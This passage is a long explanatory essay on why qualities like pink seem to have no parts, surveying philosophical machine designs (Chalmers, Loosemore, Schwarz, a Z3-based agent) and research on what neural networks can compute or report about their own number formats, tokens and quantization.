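If the front end also passed on a note that P summarises several inputs, a sensible version of the closed-world program would print "I cannot tell" instead of "It has no parts". If the front end passed on the three numbers too, the program could list them.

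The question, though, could be about either the three numbers the front end used to produce P or the few bits that store P in memory. Strictly speaking, grain concerns the bits. The back end has no information about either, but a designer could give it information about one without the other. Most of the designs below concern information lost on the way to a sensory state, so they bear on grain only if the same explanation extends to what the state itself is made of.

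### Telling colours apart without knowing how

The philosopher David Chalmers extends this idea in a 1990 sketch, which Muehlhauser quotes and which Chalmers later revised in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Light of many wavelengths enters the eye, and three types of cone reduce it to three overlapping measurements. The visual system recodes these as positions on a red–green scale, a yellow–blue scale and a scale from dark to light. Information about the original wavelengths is lost before the signal reaches the parts of the brain that control speech. Those parts also have no direct access to the neural structure that carries the result, so a person can't report that one colour is a 50-hertz firing rate.

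A machine built this way could tell two color patches apart. If someone asked how they differed, the query would return only the two categories, and the machine would output something like "That one's red and that one's green". It would give no answer about parts, because Chalmers's sketch includes no process for detecting them.

He adds that shapes strike people as less strange than colours and tastes because the visual system preserves much more of the information about shape. This prediction is useful because it ties a quality's strangeness to the amount of recoding behind it. But a heavily recoded quality could be mysterious and still seem complex, as the taste of a stew does, so strangeness isn't the same as smoothness. Chalmers also remarks that experience would seem very different if reflection were sensitive to every detail of brain structure. That is close to Metzinger's thought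 experiment about deeper introspection, and nobody has tested it either. In 2017 Chalmers said that the explanation in his book "wasn't well-developed".

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher suggests that people relate to red much as a program in the language Lisp relates to a *gensym* (short for "generated symbol"), an arbitrary label that the program can create. In his comparison, the program can test whether two gensyms are the same one but can find out nothing else about them. A program that represented colours this way could report whether a colour was the same as the last one, but it would have no information about what made the colour reddish.

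Tests of whether two colours are the same can't fully capture human colour perception, since people also see that red is closer to orange than to blue. A designer could fix this by using gensyms only for a few basic hues and storing each colour as a mixture of them. The program could then find components in orange but none in pure red. This matches how the two colours look to most people, which counts in Drescher's favour, but the program would still need a further rule to get from finding no components in pure red to concluding that there are none.

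### A search that runs out at red

In *Human and Machine Consciousness as a Boundary Effect in the Concept Analysis*, Loosemore (2012) proposes that any system with human-level intelligence must be able to analyse its own concepts. When somebody asks it what a chair is, its analysis mechanism follows links from the concept of a chair to find the simpler concepts that normally activate it, such as legs, a back and a seat. It can then analyse those concepts in the same way.

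The concept of redness has no such links. Signals from the visual system activate it directly, and the mechanism has no access to the processing that produces them. Loosemore thinks this is worse than not knowing the meaning of a word, because a person can at least spell an unfamiliar word or look it up. The mechanism is automatic and cannot recognise redness as a special case, so it still returns an answer, which is a concept of the "subjective essence" of red that contains nothing except itself. Analysing that concept returns it again. Loosemore predicts the system will report that there is definitely something it is like to experience red, but that this something is ineffable and inexplicable.

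In terms of the small program, this is a more emphatic "I cannot tell". The system outputs that red is real and that it cannot describe red, but not that red has no parts. Loosemore's mechanism comes close to the claim that red has no parts, because a closed-world program would interpret an empty result as an absence of parts. But an empty result could equally well trigger the message "This concept comes from a sensor that I can't inspect". Loosemore doesn't choose between these interpretations, since he wants to explain why consciousness seems mysterious rather than why pink seems smooth.

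He doubts that engineers could design a system without this problem, because giving the mechanism deeper access would probably only move the point where its access ends. That seems right, but moving that point would be very informative. If the system could follow links from red to three separate cone signals, it would find components in red, but it could follow the links no further. The unrepresented-grain reading predicts something similar for a person, provided the new information concerns what her sensory state consists of and not just what came before it.

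### Certainty about a bare tag

The designs so far start from what a system can find out about its colours, whereas Schwarz (2018), in *Imaginary Foundations*, starts from a practical problem in robotics. A robot has to find mushrooms, tennis balls or landmines, and it stores probabilities for claims about its surroundings. Its camera signals are ambiguous, because a red cube under white light can produce the same signal as a white cube under red light. To judge the cube's colour, the robot therefore has to combine the signal with what it already knows.

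Standard probability theory lets the robot do this if it can become certain of something when the signal arrives. It could become certain of an exact description of the electrical events in its camera, but that would require a theory of electrochemistry, which a robot that looks for mushrooms doesn't otherwise need. Schwarz instead gives it extra propositions, which could be bare tags such as "A", "B" and "C". Each possible signal makes the robot certain of one tag, and the robot uses learned probabilities to work out what that tag indicates about the world. Schwarz calls these propositions "imaginary", by analogy with imaginary numbers.

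In one of his examples, the robot looks at a tablecloth in poor light and initially gives red, green and blue a probability of 1/3 each. It expects tag A with probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. When A arrives, the probability of green becomes

(1/3 × 1/4) / (1/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/8 + 1/3 × 1/8) = 1/2.

Red and blue fall to 1/4 each. The robot is certain of A and fairly unsure about the cloth. It already expects A, so it would learn almost nothing by looking again from the same place.

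If someone asks the robot which physical facts make A true, it gives only probabilities. It might output that its senses reveal something certain that no description of the physical world settles, and it might conclude that physics is incomplete, though its world could be entirely physical. If its probability function covers no claims about the parts of tags, the robot gives no answer to a question about them. If the function covers such claims but the robot has no evidence either way, it would output "I cannot tell".

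Schwarz's robot also illustrates the unrepresented-grain reading. He points out that engineers could replace its photoreceptors with ones that produce quite different electrical signals. They would have to change which signal triggers which tag, but perhaps nothing else in the database. The robot's sensory states could then have a different vehicle, and the robot could have no information about the change.

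However, bare tags would not work on a realistic scale. In *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019), Schwarz considers an eye with a million receptors that each distinguish ten kinds of light. The number of possible patterns is a one followed by a million zeros. The visual system therefore has to compress its input into features such as edges, movements and colours before it sets any tag. He suggests that the system may save further effort by using the same features to represent outside objects. This would help explain why the pink seems to be on the wall, although the missing information concerns the perceiver.

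### The agent that Muehlhauser and Shlegeris built

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on consciousness for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, selected several of these ideas, and the programmer Buck Shlegeris implemented them in code. Their agent is a Python program that accepts two kinds of typed command. With the first, the user tells the agent that it has "experienced" a colour, which it stores as a number from 0 to 255. With the second, the user asks a question, which the agent passes to Z3, a theorem prover that works out what follows from a set of assumptions.

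The prover receives only the sizes of the differences between the colours' numbers, not the numbers themselves. The differences are measured on a colour wheel where 255 is next to 0. They are enough to answer whether the first colour was the same as the sixth, or whether it was more similar to the second or the third. But if someone asks whether the fourth colour was 20, the agent outputs "I don't know", because the prover's assumptions contradict neither the claim nor its negation.

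The agent can't do better because different sets of colours can have the same differences. Suppose it has seen colours 20, 21 and 40, which differ by 1, 19 and 20. Colours 120, 121 and 140 differ by the same amounts, and so do 40, 39 and 20. In general, adding any fixed number to every colour, reversing the direction of the wheel, or doing both leaves every difference unchanged. There are 256 × 2 = 512 such transformations, and the agent cannot distinguish between them using its evidence.

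The agent therefore also accepts that another agent could have the same colour relations with different colours, as in the puzzle about whether one person's red might be another's green. Its programmers also gave it François Kammerer's theory that an illusion of A affects someone just as a real perception of A would, even though A is absent. If A is an experience, the theory leads to a contradiction, because being affected in that way already amounts to having the experience. So the agent concludes that it cannot be wrong about its own experiences. Like people, a system that combined this conclusion with the claim that pink has no parts would be hard to talk out of that claim.

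Muehlhauser does not think the agent is a compelling answer to critics of such theories, or that it is close to being something whose welfare matters morally. He had hoped to add more features of human consciousness until critics struggled to name one that was missing, but he concluded that three or even five mechanisms would not be enough, and that ten would need an explanation so long that very few people would read it. Before starting, he had guessed that coding a mechanism would clarify something interesting about it in perhaps 20 per cent of cases, and he later lowered that estimate. He and Shlegeris did not plan to continue.

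### From "I don't know" to "it has no parts"

Muehlhauser does not report asking the agent whether its colours have parts. If the agent had a concept of parts but no assumptions about the parts of colours, it would presumably answer "I don't know" again.

Shlegeris did run into the missing step, though. He mentions Armstrong's idea that people sometimes go from not perceiving that something has a property to perceiving that it lacks it. He reports that he could not express this directly in the prover's logic, in which extra information never cancels a conclusion. But the system should give up the default conclusion "P has no parts" when it learns that its information about P is incomplete. Shlegeris suggests a *default logic*, which allows such withdrawals, but doubts that any logic of this sort would reproduce human reasoning in more than a shallow way.

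A programmer could get around the prover with one line of code that turns every "I don't know" into "no", but the agent would then contradict itself. It would deny that its fourth colour was 0, then that it was 1, and so on through all 256 numbers, while also holding that every colour it has seen has some absolute value. To avoid this, the programmer has to switch off this default wherever the agent has information that there is something it doesn't know. The agent could then treat its colours as having no parts and still admit that it doesn't know their values. The unrepresented-grain reading needed the same exception for blurred print, and here consistency alone requires it.

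The default of treating unregistered parts as absent need not be a stored belief. McDermott observes that the visual system treats surfaces as belonging to one object if they fit together, and that this assumption is built into the system without being stored as a statement. Separate surfaces can therefore be arranged to produce illusions. The default about unregistered parts could be built in too, which would explain why learning about neurons does not make pink look grainy.

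McDermott's own account of qualities suggests another way a system could come to make a positive claim about its sensory states. He thinks the brain compares colours using numbers or levels of neural activity that people cannot access. People still want to explain how they tell red from green, so they suppose that each colour has an intrinsic quality which they compare directly. A machine that did the same would need a self-model with a mistaken theory of the machine's perception. It could then output that red is intrinsic and unrelated to anything else. Whether it would add that red has no parts depends on whether its theory treats intrinsic qualities as having no parts, which McDermott's proposal does not specify.

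### Lost information and unrepresented primitives

In 2024 the computer scientist Xu Ji and colleagues proposed a more general model in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*. They describe a conscious state as activity that settles into one of a set of stable patterns in working memory, called attractors. The attractor keeps less detail than the activity that led to it, a description in words keeps less than the attractor, and a listener may recover less still. They measure ineffability as the information lost at each stage.

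In the colour program, three numbers from 0 to 255 take up 24 bits. A choice among 16 equally likely labels conveys 4 bits, so the front end loses 20 bits, and each label covers about a million colours on average. The number of lost bits is a good measure of what the back end cannot describe. But it can't determine whether a system treats a quality as simple, because all three versions of the back end lack the same 20 bits and give different answers.

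Tom Clark (not the Clark who wrote about homogeneous pink) argues in *The Content Hypothesis* that some ignorance of this kind is unavoidable. If a system had to represent each of its representations, it would need another representation for each of those, and so on without end. This would take too much time and energy, so every representational system must have basic elements that it uses but does not represent. Clark, who credits Metzinger with the idea, identifies the content of these elements with qualities such as red and sweet. The system has nothing more basic with which to describe these qualities, so they are ineffable and seem to have no components.

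The regress argument shows that a system must leave something unrepresented, but not that this must include colour states. A robot could store a description of the grain of its colour states and leave the grain of that description unrepresented. By itself, Clark's argument also supports only the report "I cannot tell".

Clark also goes further than the other designers in holding that if a system's contents are specific, ineffable, directly present and apparently intrinsic, its processing cannot be going on "in the dark". This makes the triviality objection awkward for him, because it is unclear how a program would need to differ from Drescher's to count. He would presumably answer that he means self-maintaining systems with a model of the world, but he doesn't explain why those additions should turn an unrepresented label into an experience. Clark quotes the philosopher Frances Egan, who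 doubts that any existing theory of perceptual experience explains why a tomato looks red and not green, or why seeing it has any felt quality at all. He replies that there is no public standard for what a person's red is like, so a theory need not explain why it is like that. This may answer the question about red and green, but it doesn't explain why seeing the tomato has any felt quality.

### Explaining reports and explaining experience

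Many philosophers would object that these designs explain at most why a system outputs certain sentences. A critic can accept Loosemore's mechanism in full and still ask why its failure should come with a feeling of red.

Illusionists reply that this asks for too much, because once we explain why people are so convinced that experience has special qualities, there is nothing left to explain. But they then have to give that explanation. Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga, whom Muehlhauser quotes, complain that it is easy to call a magic trick an illusion and much harder to say how it works. They suggest that there may be many illusions, each with its own mechanism. If so, smoothness could be one of the easier ones to explain.

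Loosemore's more ambitious reply is that a critic who looks at her own experience and finds that the theory has left something out is using the mechanism the theory describes. That mechanism fails to analyse red, so she finds the explanation unsatisfying. Her dissatisfaction is therefore compatible with the theory, but it may still be justified, since she would feel the same if the theory really had left something out. Loosemore concludes that experience is real, not an illusion, but that science cannot explain its nature.

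Schwarz tries to avoid focusing on sentences. He wants to explain why experience seems to have an extra, non-physical side, and he thinks this appearance comes before any disposition to talk about it. A creature without language could have the extra dimension in its model of the world. Schwarz calls the appearance of special non-physical properties an illusion, but he still thinks "I am feeling pain" is true when someone burns her fingers, because the rules of the language make the sentence correct in that sort of situation. In the 2018 paper, he says he is not making direct claims about consciousness with his model.

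The objection matters less for smoothness than for consciousness in general, because the unrepresented-grain reading already assumes that there is an experience of pink. An unconscious program can still help test whether missing information and a default are enough to produce the judgement of smoothness. But its output is weak evidence by itself, because a programmer could have typed "It has no parts" into the code. A more useful test is to tell the program, accurately, that its label leaves something out, and check whether its output changes to "I cannot tell". An irrelevant message of the same length should leave the output unchanged.

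## What a neural network can compute about its own numerical precision

In the programs described above, a designer chose what information the system could get about its own states. Nobody makes that choice for a trained neural network, because training sets its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly one unit affects another, through many automatic adjustments. The network's arithmetic may allow it to get information about its own grain, but training must also favor weights that produce a unit carrying that information.

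### Where the grain of a network lies

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. In textbooks these are real numbers with unlimited decimals, but a computer has a fixed number of bits for each one, so it rounds every result to the nearest value it can store. The stored numbers are the network's vehicle, and the gap between neighbouring storable values is its literal grain.

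Most networks use *floating-point* numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. Some bits hold the leading digits (the fraction) and others hold the power of two (the exponent). With *p* fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 lie 2<sup>−*p*</sup> apart. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, list the fraction bits of the common formats, which give these gaps:

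| Format | Total bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbours from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 32 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| float16 | 16 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| E4M3 | 8 | 3 | 0.125 |
| E5M2 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at each power of two. In bfloat16, a popular format for large networks, the gap is 0.0078 just above 1 but exactly 1 between 128 and 256, so in that range the format holds only whole numbers. Integer formats space their values evenly. If 8-bit integers represent the values from −4 to 4, the gap is about 0.031 throughout that range, four times the bfloat16 gap just above 1. Near 0.01, bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, while the integer format rounds 0.01 to zero.

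Inputs come in units too. A common design for image networks cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into one list of numbers. Shifting the picture by eight pixels may move an edge from inside one patch to across two, which can change the output slightly. These networks usually also receive a code for each patch's place in the picture, because they could not otherwise use the patches' arrangement. They therefore carry information about which patch is which, but the codes don't give the size of a patch, just as house numbers put the houses on a street in order without giving their widths.

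Processing also happens in steps. In most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total. Later layers receive only the total, although an engineer can record each layer's contribution.

### A unit that tells two formats apart

Suppose a network adds 0.003 to 1, stores the sum and then subtracts 1. In bfloat16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so 1.003 rounds down to 1 and the subtraction gives 0. Float32 has about 8 million numbers between 1 and 2, so it stores the sum almost exactly and the subtraction gives about 0.003. Multiplying the result by a weight of 1,000 gives 0 in bfloat16 and about 3 in float32. Later layers could respond to this difference as they would to any other.

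Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use the same effect in *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* to show how large a rounding error can get. For a small enough number δ, a computer returns 0 for (1/δ) × (1 + δ − 1), although the right answer is 1. The factor 1/δ corresponds to the large weight.

A network could count the fraction bits in its own number format. When a computer adds a small number to 1, the sum rounds back to 1 if the small number is no more than half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent. A row of 23 units could add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to 1, store each sum, subtract 1 and multiply the result by 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each unit would output 0 if its sum had rounded back to 1, and 1 otherwise. The outputs would add up to the number of fraction bits, which is 7 in bfloat16 and 23 in float32.

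This works only if the machine stores the intermediate sum in bfloat16. Many chips multiply bfloat16 numbers but add the products in float32 and round only the final total. If such a chip adds 1, 0.003 and −1 in a single total, it returns about 0.003 and the unit fails. To prevent this, a designer would have to put the addition in one layer and the subtraction in the next, write the sum to memory as bfloat16 in between, and stop the software from merging the two steps to save time.

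The order of the additions matters as well, even on a chip that rounds to bfloat16 after every one:

- (1 + 0.003) − 1 gives 0.
- (1 − 1) + 0.003 gives 0.003.
- (0.003 − 1) + 1 gives 0.0039, because bfloat16 has no number closer to −0.997 than −0.9961.

Park and colleagues (2026) point out that chips that do many additions in parallel often add numbers in an order that depends on the hardware. The same weights can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines that use the same number format. Every network has this kind of access, access at the level of effect, which is the lowest of the four grades.

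### Programs that measure their own arithmetic

Ordinary programs have been able to measure their own precision for decades. In 1972, the computer scientist Michael Malcolm published short Fortran routines that determine which number base a machine uses, how many digits it keeps, and whether it rounds results or cuts off the extra digits. Boldo's *Malcolm algorithm to determine the radix* gives a version of the number base test for double precision, a 64-bit format with 52 fraction bits.

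The program starts with A = 2 and keeps doubling A until A + 1 rounds back to A. This happens at 2<sup>53</sup>, where neighbouring numbers are 2 apart. The program then calculates (A + 1) − A, which gives 0, and (A + 2) − A, which gives 2. The number 2 is the first whole number that isn't lost to rounding, and it is the base of the machine's arithmetic. In bfloat16 the doubling would stop at 256.

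Both Malcolm's routines and a thermostat with the label "0.5°" stored in its memory can output their own step size. If an engineer changed the arithmetic, the routines would output the new value, but the thermostat would still display the old label. Similarly, a network could output 7 as its precision merely because one of its weights is 7. It has information about its precision only if the output changes when engineers run the same weights in a different format.

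The row of 23 units would pass this test if the machine stores the sums as required. If later layers then ignored any difference that rounding alone could have produced, the network would have access at the level of use. A designer could also connect the total to a language model's output, so that the model printed "7 fraction bits" when asked. That answer would be correct and based on a measurement, but report, as defined earlier, also requires the system to attend to its grain.

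So rounded arithmetic doesn't prevent a network from having information about its own grain. If trained networks lack that information, the reason must be how they are trained.

### Why ordinary training would not produce such a unit

Engineers usually train networks by *backpropagation*, which calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's error and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it. The calculation treats additions and multiplications as exact, so it always gives a slope of 1 for the function (1 + *x*) − 1. In bfloat16, the function's actual graph is a staircase. The output stays at 0 until *x* passes about 0.0039, then jumps to 0.0078. The calculated slope contains no information about these steps, so backpropagation is a poor way to build a unit that depends on them.

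The other obstacle is that the information would be useless to most networks. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which does not depend on whether the model runs in bfloat16 or float32. The format is usually the same for every training example, so a detector would output the same number each time, and a fixed weight could supply that number with less computation. Engineers often convert a network to a coarser format after training to save memory. A unit that measured the format would then be right where a fixed number would be wrong, but the network is no longer learning and so could not develop such a unit in response.

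If engineers switched numerical formats at random between training examples, and the correct answer depended on the format, detecting the format would reduce the network's training error. The engineers would probably still need a training method that can pick up the effects of rounding.

These considerations don't rule out a detector in some trained network, but it would have to arise more or less by accident, and nothing would protect it from later adjustments. The format still affects the output, since rounding can change which of two nearly tied words the network picks, and an outsider can infer the format from a log of the stored values.

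Networks can also be adapted to their grain without representing it. Engineers who want a network to work with 8-bit integers sometimes simulate the rounding during training. The weights then settle at values for which rounding does little harm. The size of the rounding step has shaped these weights, but no unit needs to represent it.

### A network that depended on rounding

In one older experiment, training did exploit rounding. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), a post by the AI researcher Jakob Foerster, describes what happens to float32 numbers very close to zero. The smallest positive number that float32 stores with full precision is *m* = 2<sup>−126</sup>, or about 10<sup>−38</sup>. The gap between 0 and *m* is about 8 million times wider than the gap between *m* and the next number above it. Float32 has extra numbers to fill the gap below *m*, but the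 software Foerster used switched them off in all operations except matrix multiplication and replaced any result that fell in the gap with 0.

Sums at this scale can be badly wrong. The exact total of 2.5*m*, −1.6*m* and *m* is 1.9*m*. If the computer adds the first two numbers first, it gets 0.9*m*, which it replaces with 0, so the total is *m*. If it adds the last two first, it gets −0.6*m*, which it also replaces with 0, so the total is 2.5*m*.

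Foerster built a network with three layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. In exact arithmetic, such a network can do no more than a single layer, which only adds up weighted inputs. He scaled the values inside it down towards the hole and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. Because backpropagation misses the effects of rounding, he used *evolution strategies*, which makes many small random changes to the weights, measures how well each altered network performs and moves towards the better ones. The network classified more than 99 per cent of the training images and 96.7 per cent of the test images correctly. The same network trained with backpropagation reached 94 and 92 per cent.

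The comparison changes both the training method and the role of rounding. Evolution strategies may be a better training method, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because 92 per cent is about what truly linear networks usually achieve on this task.

The network depends on the hole near zero, where the machine rounds tiny numbers to zero, but this doesn't require the network to have any information about the hole. On the four grades, the experiment shows a large effect of grain but gives no evidence of use. OpenAI reported accuracies but did not report searching for a unit that carries information about the number format. One test would be to run the trained weights on a machine that keeps the tiny numbers. Accuracy should drop if the network merely exploits the hole, whereas a network with information about the format could in principle compensate.

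The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since practical networks do not work with values around 10<sup>−38</sup>. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) have since proved a much more general result in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network reproduces the rounded function exactly, even if the network has no nonlinear functions. This is partly because a floating-point format contains only finitely many inputs in that range. Rounding errors produce all the behaviour that a linear network could not produce in exact arithmetic. The proof constructs the weights and does not show that training would find them. Such a network could owe nearly all its abilities to its grain and still have no unit that represents the size of its steps.

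The 2026 paper by Park and colleagues adds that a network can represent every function on a set of inputs only if its first layer can produce different outputs for any two of them. If two inputs produce the same first-layer output whatever the weights, later layers cannot separate them.

### Letters inside tokens

Language models seem to face a severe version of this limit, because the letters of a text are gone before the first layer. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It has typically built its list of tokens by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging pairs that often occur together. The model receives an identifying number for each token and uses it to look up a list of values, the token's *embedding*. If "orange" is one token, the model receives one number instead of six letters. But different tokens have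 different numbers, so the model can still learn facts about each one, including its spelling.

Token boundaries are part of the grain of the model's vehicle, since they determine how many separate units carry a sentence, while letters are part of the text itself. When a model spells "orange", it recovers detail that the tokenizer left out. This is more like recovering the wavelengths behind a colour than finding the cells that represent the colour.

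Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a classifier to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contains a given letter. Because longer tokens contain more letters, they matched the tokens with and without the letter for length. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The classifier reached 84.0 per cent with embeddings from GPT-J and 75.5 per cent with those from GPT-2, both older public models, and 66.7 per cent with those from a small model the researchers trained themselves.

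To find out where this information comes from, they retrained the small model on altered text. In one version they replaced every letter at random, so that spelling was unrelated to meaning or grammar. The classifier then performed at chance when whole words served as tokens, but still reached 58.2 per cent with a standard tokenizer. This is because the tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, which affects where it cuts a string, so some tokens follow each other more often than others in a way that depends on their letters. With a simplified tokenizer whose rules they had set themselves, accuracy was 62.4 per cent, and it fell to 50.1 per cent once they removed the patterns that the rules create.

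The way the tokenizer divides text leaves traces in the training data, and these traces help predict the next token. The model's number format leaves no comparable trace on a web page. This difference is a good reason to expect trained models to carry more information about their tokens than about their precision.

But a token's embedding doesn't contain its full spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models of about 7 billion weights on single tokens of at least five letters. For three of the models, a classifier could read the first letter from the embedding more than 80 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell steadily for later letters. Yet one of the three, LLaMA3-8B, spelled 94.41 per cent of the tokens correctly. The weakest model, Amber-6.7B, spelled 58.86 per cent correctly. The researchers then applied the same kind of classifier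 to the intermediate layers. In most of the models, its accuracy dropped after the early layers and then rose sharply. In LLaMA3-8B, the rise came a little under halfway through the network. The model apparently assembles the spelling while it processes the request.

These models can output the letters of a token, so this detail is reportable in the loose sense that applies to any program's output. But they probably learned much of it from text, as a person might learn the density of receptors in the retina from a textbook.

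Position within a token is harder for models than spelling. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, put four kinds of question to seven models from 2023 and 2024:

| Question | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter occur in a word? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters does the word have? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
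| Where does it last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the errors show that grain affects some answers about a word and has little effect on others. The models found a letter's first position less often when the token containing it was longer. The average correlation was −0.23, so token length accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation, but for GPT-4o's answers it had a stronger correlation than any other property tested. The number of tokens in a word had almost no correlation with how well the models counted a letter in it (−0.05).

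### Correct counts that do not reach the output

In a study of smaller models, information about letters was decodable but did not reach the output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested models with 2 to 9 billion weights on prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models scored close to 33 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly.

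Yet the researchers found information about the letters in the early and middle layers. To see what happened to it, they copied internal states from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measured how much this raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. A few components, mostly in the last two layers, lowered it. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. The experiment clearly shows that an outsider can extract information that the model's answer does not reflect. It is less clear that the early layers already contain the count itself, since a classifier can sometimes combine scattered clues that the network never combines.

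These scores seem hard to reconcile with the 77 per cent average for counting in the earlier test. Part of the difference may come from the words each test used. A model that almost always answers "1" does well if most letters occur once, and Uzan and Pinter found that accuracy fell as the true count rose. Most of Uzan and Pinter's models were also much larger.

The prompts don't show how the models treat missing information about parts, because a model can hardly continue "The number of p's in apple is" with "I cannot tell". Tokens are also an imperfect stand-in for shades of pink, because a language model has processed a great deal of text about the letters in words, whereas nothing in ordinary vision describes the cells behind a colour.

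Ordinary training also leaves out useful information about letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that building the letters of each token into its embedding improved models of different sizes on standard tests, most of them not obviously related to spelling. If training fails to supply information that would reduce a model's errors, it is even less likely to supply information about number formats, which would not reduce them.

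### Moving the boundaries between tokens

Token boundaries come closer to grain in the strict sense, and engineers can move them without changing the text. For example, they can split "orange" into "or" and "ange", although the model's tokenizer would normally produce a single token. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that models tuned to follow instructions perform surprisingly well with divisions that never occurred in their training. For arithmetic and computer code, a more intuitive division can improve the results.

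Dividing the same sentence into different tokens gives the model a different vehicle for representing it, but often barely changes the output. This resembles the way a wall looks smooth across parts of the retina with very different densities of cones. However, the division of the text is already part of the model's input, since the model receives different tokens and usually a different number of them. An outsider can read off the boundaries, and later layers could in principle use them too. Stable output doesn't show that the model lacks this information, because the model may carry it without needing it to answer the question. To test whether a model can report the division, one would have to vary the division without changing the text and ask the model which of two divisions it had received.

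## Experiments on what neural networks can report about their own internal states

*Quantization* converts a trained network's weights to a coarser number format, so researchers can run the same network in several formats and ask it which one it is using. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) tried this in *Anosognosia in LLMs* with four public language models of 8 to 32 billion weights, and none could reliably identify its format. Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which people do not recognise their own impairments.

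### Asking a network how its weights are rounded

Izawa and colleagues ran each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, using several rounding methods. They asked each model whether anyone had modified it, whether its weights were quantized and how many bits each weight had, with 240 versions of each question. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

The answers at 8 bits were much the same as at 16. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B's answers described it as quantized more often, but two other models' answers hardly changed, and the results varied a lot with the rounding method. Showing a model some of its own text beforehand did not consistently help.

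The models' internal states contained information about the format, although the models could not report it. Izawa and colleagues gave the same prompts to all three versions of a model and trained a simple classifier to tell the versions apart from their activations, the values that a network computes while it processes an input. Before the first quantized layer, the classifier was right a third of the time, as expected from guessing. Immediately after that layer it was right nearly 100 per cent of the time, and in later layers it stayed above 80 per cent. A similar classifier that used only the text each version wrote was right just under 40 per cent of the time.

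It is less clear that an outsider could decode the *grain*. Rounding permanently moves each weight to a nearby value, which produces a slightly different network with slightly different activations. A classifier trained on examples from all three networks can learn these differences without learning anything about the size of the rounding steps.

A further experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers trained a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, and attached it to all three versions of a model. With the adapter, the models gave the right number of bits every time, even for question wordings not used in training. In a control on the two smaller models, the researchers trained an adapter on three identical 16-bit copies with different labels, and accuracy stayed at chance. But the skill did not carry over to new rounding methods, where the 8-bit versions always answered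 "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers kept the method and changed only how many weights shared a scaling factor. Training on two methods did not solve the problem. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the adapter matches particular fingerprints to particular labels. The row of 23 units described earlier would do better, because it would count the fraction bits even in new formats.

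The experiment is also limited as a test of smoothness because these methods round the weights but leave the activations in their usual format. Activations carry a network's representation of its current input, while weights are more like the connections between brain cells. So the models failed to report the grain of the machinery that produces their vehicles, not the grain of the vehicles themselves.

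*Building Self-Awareness of LLMs Over Weight Quantization* (Poon and Xu, 2025) had reported the opposite result, that many models could accurately detect whether they were compressed, especially when the prompt included reference examples. Izawa and colleagues object that the examples revealed the labels and that the study did not compare the models' accuracy with guessing. The missing comparison is a serious problem because a model that always outputs "compressed" will be correct in every test where it is compressed.

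Quantization can still affect what models say about themselves. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), 48 people judged models' explanations of their own answers and found those from full-precision models more trustworthy and coherent than those from quantized models. Rounding can make a model's explanations worse without the model having any information about the rounding.

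### Right answers from the wrong source

A network can describe itself correctly without access to its internal states by repeating what its training text says about networks. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. People write this about their own poems, so the model probably learned it from them. The same process can produce true statements. If most text about language models mentions 16-bit weights, a model may answer "16-bit" whatever its format, and it will be right whenever it is run at 16 bits.

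A model may also base reports about its internal states on its own visible output. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature tends to produce strange text, which the model can read. Comșa and Shanahan count a correct guess of the temperature from this text as a minimal case of introspection, because an internal setting caused an accurate report.

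*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this criterion is too weak. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up. She can then correctly say whether she has a fever, but she didn't learn this by introspection.

In one experiment, four models from OpenAI and Google wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their sampling temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" if the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" if it asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, the models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

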